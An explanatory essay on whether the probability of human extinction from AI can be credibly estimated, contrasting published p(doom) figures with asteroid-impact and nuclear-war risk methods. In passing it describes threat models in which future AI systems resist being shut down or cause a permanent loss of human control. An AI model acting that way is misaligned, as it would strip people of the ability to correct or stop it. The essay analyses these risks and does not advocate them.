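# Estimating the Probability of Human Extinction from AI: Whether It Can Be Done and What a Credible Method Requires

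## What the published probabilities claim and what could support them

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would be the death of every human being caused by AI systems, either because people use the systems as weapons or because people lose control of them. Many people who build, study or regulate AI give a probability for this, informally called p(doom). Some use the term to mean the probability of literal extinction, while others, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

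Researchers also estimate the probability of other disasters of this size, such as asteroid impact and nuclear war. For asteroids, they have a long record of smaller impacts and a good physical theory. They have no comparable record or theory for AI, and the published estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%. Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether any method could narrow that range or give a reason to believe one figure over another.

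### The figures in circulation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", an estimate that *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes and criticizes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that the position was not new. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, though he has also said that anyone who offers such a number is reporting a gut feeling. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,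 for his p(doom) in 2025, he said that he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published an older and influential set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), giving the chance that each of several threats causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird's (2020) public database of such estimates lists the main ones: about 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI", 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 for climate change, 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano and 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid or comet. Ord's total is about 1 in 6.

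These estimates all appear in one column, although the grounds for them differ greatly. Nearly all of the 1 in 6 total comes from four entries: AI, engineered pandemics, and two catch-all categories, one for other human-made risks (1 in 50) and one for unforeseen ones (1 in 30). Those four have little or no record of past cases. The remaining entries add up to roughly 1 in 300.

Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. He wrote that they should show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times higher or lower. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even this surprisingly confident. A reader of Aird's post pointed out that the two caveats are equivalent, because a number correctly rounded to the nearest power of ten is off by at most a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For AI, the possible error is also larger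 on the low side, because the true risk could be a hundred or a thousand times lower than Ord's 1 in 10 but at most ten times higher.

### What a probability can mean

The most traditional meaning of probability is long-run frequency. A fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a three because, over many rolls, about a sixth of them come up three. On this view, known as frequentism, a probability requires repeated events. The statistician Steven Stern applied this requirement to Ord's total in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) and found that it was not met, because extinction can happen only once.

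A probability can also come from a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example from Sherlock Holmes in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Before a stakeout, Holmes says the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, that neither the man nor the detectives know which one, and that the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Holmes then calculates the odds by counting the possibilities, without using data from past stakeouts. His figure is exact if the model is right, but useless if the man is after something else.

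The remaining meaning is degree of belief. Somebody who gives AI extinction 10% is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. Such beliefs are personal, but they have to obey rules, and the main rule for changing them is Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

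Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If both see a piece of evidence that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, they move to about 53% and 1%. After five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, they reach 99.99% and 99%, and their starting points barely matter. Evidence settles disagreements this way in most of science. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, observe that the evidence on existential risks is too sparse for this to happen, so the starting belief, or prior, counts for far more than it should.

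A probability, in the sense of a degree of belief, can apply to a one-off event such as human extinction. The common objection that one-off events have no probability is sound if probability means frequency. But tomorrow is also a one-off, and a weather forecaster can sensibly give a 1 in 6 chance of rain. Stern explains that the forecasting is what repeats. If the forecaster is good, rain follows about a sixth of such forecasts. For extinction, nobody has a long run of similar forecasts against which to check the person who holds the belief.

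Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the best-known critics of p(doom), accept this reply. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they allow that good grounds for an AI figure could emerge one day, though they do not expect it soon. They object that the existing figures have no such grounds. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, any reader would ask for evidence, and they want readers to ask the same of any p(doom).

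Stern's gentler suggestion, to read Ord's table as a ranking and ignore the values, discards too much information. Anyone dividing money between asteroid defence and AI safety needs to know whether the risk from AI is ten times the risk from asteroids or a hundred thousand times. Ord meant his orders of magnitude to convey this, but whether they do depends on how he arrived at them.

### Three routes to an estimate

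Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways in which a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. One is an inductive estimate, which is based on how often an event occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among drivers in the same city and narrows the set by age and type of car. Choosing a different reference class might shift the insurer's figure by 20%, which is still accurate enough to sell insurance. For AI extinction, nobody has found a close reference class.

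A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event happens, as Holmes's did. The asteroid figure combines induction with deduction, because physics lets researchers extend the record of small impacts to large ones that no one has seen. The nearest equivalent for AI has been an attempt to predict how much computing power a machine would need to match a person, assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption holds, the method estimates only when capable machines will arrive, not whether people would keep control of them.

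A subjective estimate is a forecaster's judgement, which a sceptic has to take on trust, perhaps because the forecaster has done well on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a subjective estimate still needs inductive or deductive reasons and merely spares the forecaster from explaining them. Some forecasters say much the same of their own estimates. Aird's database quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calling his own 10% "kind of a random number" and adding that he would give different numbers if asked again. In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the field, moved between 50%, 40% and 33% for the chance that humanity does not survive AI.

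Still, a "subjective" probability can be anything from a number someone offers on a conference stage to one reached after months of listing reasons. Beard and colleagues insist on this difference, arguing that anyone who states a degree of belief must also give their reasons, so that others can challenge or update it. Those reasons are past cases, theories and analogies, which a sceptic can examine one at a time. We can therefore infer less about a figure's quality from the label "subjective" than Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase suggests.

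Beard and colleagues also classified the methods more finely, sorting those behind 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard into ten groups. They rated each group informally, including on accessibility, meaning how easily a small research team could apply the method.

| Method | How it works | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | General reasoning, for instance about how likely we are to live early in human history | Very low | Very low | High |
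| Extrapolation and toy models | Frequencies of past or smaller events, extended by a simple formula | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Combinations of failures that would lead to the disaster | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Fault trees that allow for dependence between the parts | High to medium | High | Low |
| Adapted large-scale models | Existing models of climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits | High | High | Very low |
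| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Opinion surveys | The average of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Weighted aggregation | An average that favours people with better records | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Training and structured discussion around the question | High to medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | The price at which people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium |

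Every source on AI in the 2020 review, which predates the larger forecasting tournaments, relied at least partly on someone's opinion. A more formal method would not have guaranteed agreement. Two groups of researchers used the same toy model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude because they interpreted the historical data differently.

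Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), points out in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the methods with the best results in the ratings are the hardest to use, and concludes that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. He adds that a decision does not always require a number, since an action that lowers a risk at no cost is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept the trade-off but think that researchers could easily improve on both counts. They have a point, since writing down one's reasoning and uncertainty takes little effort. They found that most authors had not done this, and attribute the omission to those authors' fear for their reputations.

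### The event, the deadline and the policies assumed

Baum had a more basic complaint about the studies in the review. An existential catastrophe is a harm above some threshold, so its probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm passes the threshold, given the event)

He says most of the studies left out the second part and so did not estimate existential catastrophe. For AI, the threshold makes a large difference. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a serious loss of control over AI systems this century, and thinks half of such cases would be permanent and one in twenty would kill everyone. Their p(doom) is 10% if doom means a permanent loss of control, and 1% if it means extinction.

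Three thresholds are in common use. Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, also includes an unrecoverable collapse and an inescapable dystopia. A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of the people alive, which today means more than 800 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that uses roughly this last threshold, with separate questions about such a death toll from any cause and one caused directly by AI.

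Extinction would be both an existential catastrophe and a global catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than either. The definitions don't settle which of those two is more probable, because each can happen without the other. A regime that used AI to hold power permanently would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed comparatively few people. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but more than seven billion people would be left to recover from it.

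Hubinger, Ord and Christiano have all given figures of about 10%, but for different things. Hubinger's is the probability that all humans die. Ord's is the probability of existential catastrophe, and Aird could not tell whether "unaligned AI" in Ord's table covers only systems that seize power for themselves or also systems that obey a malicious owner or upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. Christiano's is the share of the future's expected value that he thinks humanity loses through the risk of failing to align AI, rather than the probability of an event, so a 20% chance of losing half the value would give the same figure. Low estimates also depend on what they cover. James Fodor's critique of Ord's book put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 1/200 of Ord's figure, but it considered only one pathway and left out misuse.

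The deadline is easier to state, but it can still be left out or changed when someone else reports the estimate. Amodei's 25% has no deadline. Hubinger's ten-year period would end in September 2036, but Shendruk, writing about a week after Hubinger's post, gives the claim as a more than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030.

A forecast also depends on the policies that the forecaster assumes. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the difficulty with asteroids. Without human action, asteroid risk is the rate at which large rocks would strike Earth. The figure drops if it includes the chance that people would see a rock coming and deflect it. It would be foolish to cite the lower figure as a reason to give up the defence that lowered it, so the sensible baseline excludes precautions. Climate risk also has a usable baseline, in which nobody cuts emissions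 for the sake of the climate. The same approach fails for AI, because without human action there is no AI and therefore no risk. A baseline in which companies make their systems more capable and do nothing about safety is hard to imagine, because customers want systems that do as they are told, and companies work on control and reliability as part of making a product.

The commenter's conclusion that probabilities are useless for AI seems hasty. If there is no natural baseline, the forecaster has to choose one and state it, much as climate scientists publish separate figures for separate paths of emissions. Few people who quote a p(doom) state their baseline, and those who do choose different ones. Beard and colleagues assume "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing risks about as much as they do now, and suspect that this overstates the danger. Ord assumed a stronger response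 and wrote that his figures would have been substantially higher under business as usual. He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected people to remove in time. Taken literally, this puts the total risk under business as usual at 1 in 3, double his own estimate. In September 2026, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "without more robust alignment", he expects a permanent loss of control, after which most people could die.

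Without such a condition, an estimate mixes a view about the technology with a guess about politics. Suppose one person puts the risk at 30% if governments take no strong precautions and 5% if they do, and thinks the two are equally likely. Their overall estimate is 17.5%. A second person puts the risk at 17.5% whatever governments do. The two have the same p(doom), but they should disagree about whether the precautions are worth taking.

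### Converting to annual hazards

Figures with different deadlines need a common unit. The usual one is the annual hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard has the same value h every year, humanity gets through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. A probability P over the whole period then corresponds to

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For 10% in ten years, 0.9^(1/10) is 0.9895, and the hazard is about 1.05% a year. For 2% between the middle of 2026 and the end of 2050, T is 24.5, 0.98^(1/24.5) is 0.9992, and the hazard is about 0.08% a year. Dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the same answers here, but for large probabilities the result is far too low. The highest figure in Scribner's article is 99.99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Spread over a century, it would mean a hazard of 8.8% a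 year, while division would give 1%.

| Estimate | Probability | Event | Period | Constant annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | above 1.05% |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | cannot be calculated |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 0.11% |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | the same, by one pathway | 100 years | 0.0005% |
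| Ord, 2020 | 0.1% | existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 100 years | 0.001% |
| Ord, 2020 | 0.0001% | existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet | 100 years | 0.000001% |

Hubinger's annual figure is therefore at least ten times Ord's, even though it covers a narrower event. Shendruk's version sets the deadline at the end of 2030, which would make the figure about 2.4% a year, more than double what Hubinger wrote.

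A constant hazard is convenient for such comparisons, but it poorly describes what most people believe about AI, because the systems they fear do not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Scribner cites, judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. On that view, the hazard starts near zero and rises as systems learn to plan over long periods and resist being shut down. It may later fall if people find out how to control such systems or agree not to build them. A hazard of zero for four years, 5.1% in each of the next two and zero afterwards gives the same 10% probability over ten years as a constant hazard of 1.05% a year. Over a century, the constant hazard gives 65%, while the other still gives 10%.

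Uncertainty about the hazard also makes the risk over a century lower than the first decade's risk would suggest. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views, that AI poses no threat of extinction and that it poses a 20% risk every decade. The risk for the first decade is again 10%. But each decade of survival would make the harmless view more credible, so the total for the century comes to about 45%, instead of the 65% that a constant 10% risk per decade would give. Forecasters of asteroid impacts largely avoid these problems because the population of rocks near the Earth hardly changes in a hundred years, so they can use this year's hazard for next year too.

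## How the risk of an asteroid impact is calculated

Researchers estimate the risk from asteroids in a given year by calculating how often bodies of a given size hit the Earth and how much harm such a body would do. For a large one, that harm means dust, darkness and failed harvests. Researchers can check the rate of impacts against decades of observations, but nobody has observed the effects of a large impact.

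### From fireballs to a formula

Small asteroids often explode in the atmosphere, and the brightness and duration of the flash show how much energy they released. US satellites detected about 300 of these fireballs between February 1994 and September 2002, as Science News' *Bursting in Air* reported, from objects that were probably 1 to 10 metres across. The size follows from the energy if researchers know roughly how dense the object was and how fast it was moving:

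E = (π/12) × density × speed² × D³

E is the energy and D is the diameter. *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors* (Brown, Assink and colleagues, 2013) uses a typical density of 3,000 kg per cubic metre and a typical speed of 20.3 km per second. With these values, a body 10 metres across has the energy of 77 kilotons of TNT. A body 1 km across is a hundred times as wide, so it has a million times the energy, or 77 million kilotons.

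In 2002 the astronomer Peter Brown and others fitted a formula to the satellite data. Ramírez Torralba, Jehn and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation of Sky Surveys with the Flyeye Telescope*, give it as

log₁₀ N = 1.568 − 2.70 × log₁₀ D

where N is the number of bodies at least D metres across that hit the Earth in a year. With the density and speed above, this is the same as N = 3.7 × E^(−0.90), with E in kilotons. A relationship of this kind is a power law: each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts about eight times rarer, however large or small the bodies are. For bodies of 10 metres or more, the formula gives 0.074 impacts a year, or one in about 14 years.

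There is a physical reason to expect something like a power law. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, explains that asteroids have been colliding and breaking up for billions of years. When a big one breaks, its fragments are together more likely to suffer further collisions, which produce still smaller pieces. The same process works at every scale, so it seems reasonable to extend the formula beyond the sizes the satellites detected.

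### Extending the formula to 1 km

For a body 1 km across, log₁₀ D is 3, so log₁₀ N is 1.568 − 8.10 = −6.532, or one impact every 3.4 million years on average. The published uncertainty in the slope (2.70 ± 0.08) gives a range of 2 million to 6 million years.

Telescopes provide another way to reach the same quantity, by counting the asteroids that could hit us. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimate that 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects are larger than 1 km. They started from more than 15,000 objects detected by the Catalina Sky Survey and corrected for those the survey would have missed. They also needed infrared measurements, because a small, bright asteroid can look just like a large, dark one in ordinary light. An average near-Earth asteroid has about a 2 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year, according to Brown and colleagues, so

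830 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ impacts a year

or one in about 600,000 years. Nesvorný and colleagues get 1.5 to 1.7 per million years from their own model of the orbits.

The 2002 formula's result is therefore too low by a factor of five or six, and the survey's estimate is well outside the formula's error range. Later fits to small impacts are no more accurate. The table extends three of them to 1 km, using the same density and speed throughout.

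| Basis of the estimate | Impacts per year, 10 m or larger | Average interval, 1 km or larger |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite fireballs, 2002 fit | 0.074 | 3.4 million years |
| Satellite and infrasound fireballs, 2013 fit | 0.17 | 70,000 years |
| Infrasound from 1960 to 1974, 2009 fit | 0.33 | 12,000 years |
| The same without the event of 3 August 1963 | 0.24 | 150,000 years |
| Telescope count × 2 in a billion | 0.013 | 600,000 years |

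The fitted impact rates differ by less than a factor of five for 10-metre objects and by nearly 300 for 1 km objects. One of the fits comes from *An estimate of the terrestrial influx of large meteoroids from infrasonic measurements* (Silber, ReVelle and colleagues, 2009), which uses ten explosions recorded by a network of pressure sensors. The largest, off South Africa in 1963, was the only one that no other kind of instrument had confirmed. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) lists the fit with and without it. Leaving it out lowers the rate by about a quarter at 10 metres, but by a factor of 13 at 1 km.

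One reason the fits are inaccurate is that asteroid sizes don't follow a single power law. In the main fit by Nesvorný and colleagues, there are about 6.5 million near-Earth objects larger than 10 metres, 30,000 larger than 100 metres and 780 larger than 1 km. The number falls about 220-fold between 10 and 100 metres, but only about 40-fold between 100 metres and 1 km. Under the 2002 formula, it would fall 500-fold each time.

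The other reason is that satellites and pressure sensors detect several times more 10-metre impacts than the telescope counts imply. In the 2002 fit, this excess happens to cancel part of the error in the slope. The 2013 fit has a more realistic slope overall, but at the smallest sizes it gives about ten times as many impacts as the telescope counts imply, and this excess continues up to 1 km.

Astronomers haven't settled which impact rate for 10-metre objects is right. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, still found a tenfold discrepancy and examined whether larger asteroids break up as they pass close to a planet. Cheng and Scolnic find a smaller discrepancy for some records and think comets missing from the models may explain part of it.

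These researchers made the fits to describe small bodies, and 1 km is far outside their data. But extrapolation can produce errors this large even with a known mechanism and good measurements. We know the size of the errors only because telescopes can count the large bodies directly, and nobody can do the same for the largest AI disasters.

### Replacing the sample with a census

For the coming century, astronomers can improve on an average impact rate by finding the asteroids and calculating their paths. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth objects larger than 1 km. Boslough and Harris (2014), in *Post-Chelyabinsk Risk Assessment for Near Earth Objects (NEOs)*, reported that the survey had catalogued about 90% of them and that none was on a collision course.

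Without a catalogue, the chance that a body larger than 1 km hits the Earth within a hundred years is about 1 in 6,000. If 90% of the 830 are known to be harmless for that period, only the other 83 count:

83 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 60,000. The survey didn't move any asteroids. It changed what people know, much as looking both ways does before crossing a road, to use Boslough's comparison. If one of the 830 had been on course to hit us, the same work would have raised the probability to nearly 100% and given people time to deflect it.

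This calculation requires an estimate of how many asteroids remain undiscovered. One method simulates the survey to estimate which asteroids it would miss. Another measures what share of the asteroids that telescopes detect are already in the catalogue. If nine in ten are, the catalogue is roughly 90% complete. For large objects, *NEOMOD 2* (2023) found that the two methods agree within their margins of error.

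The calculation also assumes that undiscovered asteroids resemble the known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) concludes that undiscovered objects are probably on familiar kinds of orbit. Comets that spend nearly all their time in the outer solar system are an exception, because astronomers can't see them until they are heading toward the inner solar system.

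The census is much less complete for smaller asteroids. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) estimated that astronomers had found 38% of those larger than 140 metres, and expected NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope to help raise this to about 76% after five years. The risk from asteroids of this size is still estimated mostly by sampling. They hit the Earth about once in 11,000 years, according to the 2025 study, but that figure comes from only three impacts in its calculation, and one more or one fewer would have changed the estimated rate by a third.

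### A probability that rose and collapsed

A newly discovered asteroid may have an alarming probability of impact for a while. Astronomers found 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, in December 2024, and their first observations did not rule out a collision with the Earth in 2032. The probability passed 1% on 27 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning about an asteroid. Further observations ruled out that collision, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

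The estimated probability of an impact can rise before it falls to zero. As a simplified example, suppose the first measurements leave an asteroid equally likely to be anywhere along a line 1.27 million km long. The Earth, which is 12,700 km wide, lies on that line, so the chance of a collision is 1%. A better measurement halves the length of the line, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2%. The next measurement shortens the line so that it no longer reaches the Earth, and the chance drops to zero.

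The original 1% estimate wasn't a mistake, since about 99 in 100 asteroids with that probability of impact should miss. Astronomers' estimates can be checked over many such cases, as weather forecasts can.

NASA could not rule out an impact with the Moon for another year. NASA (2026) had put the chance at 4.3% for 22 December 2032, but ruled out a collision after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. It now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km from the lunar surface. According to the agency, the asteroid's orbit had not changed, and the new observations only made the estimate of that orbit more precise.

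### Whether a strike would kill everyone

The second half of Baum's formula is the chance that the harm passes the threshold, and estimates of it are much weaker than estimates of the impact rate. According to a footnote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, researchers use data from nuclear tests and some physical assumptions to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide.

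Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the first assessment of this kind in 1994. Boslough reports that they put the size threshold for a global catastrophe between 0.5 and 3 km and assumed that any impact above it would kill a quarter of the world's people. The threshold matters because smaller asteroids are much more common. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) uses a count of 3,380 near-Earth objects larger than 420 metres, about four times the number larger than 1 km. Lowering the threshold from 1 km to 420 metres would therefore make a catastrophic impact roughly four times as likely.

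Researchers have had trouble predicting the damage even from small impacts. In February 2013 a 19-metre asteroid exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and Brown and colleagues found that the usual formulas, which are based on nuclear weapons, overestimated the blast. They concluded that earlier damage estimates for asteroids near the smallest dangerous size were too high. Boslough thinks the estimates for larger asteroids may be too low. Recent simulations suggest that their airbursts could be far worse than researchers had imagined, and that a smaller asteroid than previously thought could cause a global catastrophe.

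All these thresholds are for global catastrophe, and Boslough's review gives no size at which everyone would die. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 km across. Boslough puts the chance of a similar impact at about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million a century, which happens to equal Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet. But an impact of that size might not kill every human, because humans, unlike dinosaurs, can store food and prepare for a decade of darkness. I know of no past case we could use to estimate how likely it is that everyone would die.

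The impact rate limits how much this ignorance matters. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid larger than 1 km hits Earth this century is 1 in 60,000. If one such impact in 100 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 million. If one in 10,000 would, it is 1 in 600 million. Even if every such impact would kill everyone, the risk would be 1 in 60,000, unless the rate has been miscalculated.

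### What makes the estimate credible

The impact rate is more trustworthy than the extinction estimate because it is based on many observed cases. Researchers have recorded hundreds of fireballs and catalogued thousands of asteroids, so a single odd observation has little effect on the count of large bodies, although one did greatly affect the infrasound fit, which used only ten observations.

The process also stays nearly the same from one century to the next, with possible exceptions among small bodies. Brown and colleagues suspect that the number of asteroids between 10 and 50 metres across is out of its long-run balance, perhaps because larger asteroids broke up fairly recently. Astronomers also know the mechanism, since gravity governs the orbits, so they can calculate where a particular asteroid will be in 2032 without having observed an earlier impact.

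Independent checks have exposed errors that a single team might have missed. Universe Today's *Good News Everyone! There are Fewer Deadly Undiscovered Asteroids than we Thought* describes how the asteroid researcher Alan Harris found a rounding problem in his counts of large objects after another scientist's estimates disagreed with them.

New data can raise or lower the estimate. Chapman and Morrison's calculation implied an average of a few thousand deaths a year, nearly all from rare, enormous impacts. According to Boslough, the surveys may have lowered this estimate to about 100, though the possibility that smaller asteroids are more dangerous than expected offsets part of the reduction.

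## How the risk of nuclear catastrophe is estimated

Researchers have less evidence for estimating the risk of nuclear war than for asteroids, but more than for AI. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so researchers cannot measure how often modern nuclear wars happen. They can draw on eight decades without one, some counts of false alarms, and a fair idea of how a government would order a launch. The main unknown is what a few leaders would decide in a few minutes, which physics cannot predict.

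### Estimating a rate from zero events

By August 2026, 81 years had passed without a nuclear attack. Dividing zero events by 81 years gives a rate of zero, which is obviously too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a remedy in the eighteenth century. His rule starts by treating every annual probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' theorem. If s events have happened in n years, the probability for next year is

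(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no events in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a starting belief with more weight near 0% and 100%. His version, (s + 0.5) / (n + 1), gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Nothing in the record favours one starting belief over the other.

Another calculation needs no starting belief. It looks for the annual rate u at which 81 quiet years would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

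(1 − u)^81 = 0.05

The answer, known as the 95% upper bound, is about 3.6%. (For a long record, 3 divided by the number of years is a good shortcut.)

Much lower rates also fit the record. Under Laplace's rule, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.06% and 3.6% a year. Under Jeffreys' version, the 90% range is about 0.002% to 2.3%. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe is 44% at a rate of 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%. Someone who initially considered those two rates equally likely would now be only 68% sure of the lower one.

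These rules also ignore severity. Nobody has fought a nuclear war of any size since 1945, so Laplace's rule gives the same probability, 1.2% a year, for a single bomb on a battlefield and for a war that kills a billion people.

All of this assumes a constant rate, but the rate has almost certainly changed. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, while the total number of weapons rose until the 1980s and then fell. The risk can also jump within a year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that US intelligence in autumn 2022 saw a 50% chance of Vladimir Putin ordering the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops at Kherson.

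Even the starting date is a matter of judgement. Counting 1945 as a year with an event would double Laplace's estimate to 2.4%. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains that 1945 is a poor guide because the Second World War began before anyone had nuclear weapons, and no other country could retaliate when the United States used them.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) counted from about 1975, when the current warning systems and launch procedures came into use. This gave them 37 years of data and an upper bound of 8% a year. Counting from the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 gives 35 years, a Laplace estimate of 2.7% and an upper bound of 8.2%. Discarding the older years raises the estimate even though no new evidence of danger has appeared, because with less data the estimate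 depends more on the starting belief, which in Laplace's method averages 50% a year.

### Near misses

Several incidents since 1945 might have led to nuclear war, and researchers have tried to use them as extra data. In 1960, US radar picked up the rising moon, and early-warning systems reported a Russian missile attack with "99.9% certainty", according to Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*. In 1979, a technician loaded a training tape of an attack into a live warning computer. In 1995, Russian systems misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached the Russian leadership.

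Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents, one of which is the Second World War itself. Simply counting more of the other 59 as near misses barely changes the estimate. If a researcher accepts only ten as serious, there are 0.12 near misses a year, and since none of the ten led to war, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will. Multiplying the two gives a 1.0% chance of war a year. If the researcher accepts all 59, there are 0.73 near misses a year with a 1 in 61 chance each, which gives 1.2%. The change is small because each extra near miss raises the yearly rate but lowers the estimated chance that any one of them leads to war.

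To learn more, researchers need to know how close each incident came to war. If five of them each had a 10% chance of causing one, they alone contributed an average risk of 0.6% a year, compared with 0.006% if the chance was 0.1% each. Historians disagree by at least this much. Baum and colleagues contrast a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and others, which argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, with a 2017 study by Bruno Tertrais, which argues that none has come close since 1945. Tertrais sees a false alarm that operators recognise in time as evidence that the safeguards work.

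Sometimes the facts are in dispute. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo for launch, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow it. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm the commander, who was never close to launching.

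The number of safeguards left also matters. After a US bomber accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, an official report found that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. That is evidence that the switch worked, but also that the other safeguards can fail together.

### A fault tree for war by false alarm

Researchers can divide the path to war into steps and estimate each one, instead of rating whole incidents. A fault tree is a diagram of these steps. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough.

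Barrett and colleagues built such a tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly believes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. Their model follows the US procedure and assumes that Russia's is similar. When one sensor reports a possible missile, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second kind of sensor also reports it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who must decide before the missiles would arrive whether to launch. In the model, an unresolved alarm from a single sensor can also reach the president during a crisis.

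| Input | Value in the model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conferences | 43 to 255 a year | US counts, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | none or two a year | US counts, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a US–Russia crisis begins | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | the Cuban missile crisis, as one case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | the Cuban missile crisis |
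| Average time to resolve a first alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | earlier studies |
| Time available to decide | almost none to about 25 minutes | earlier studies |
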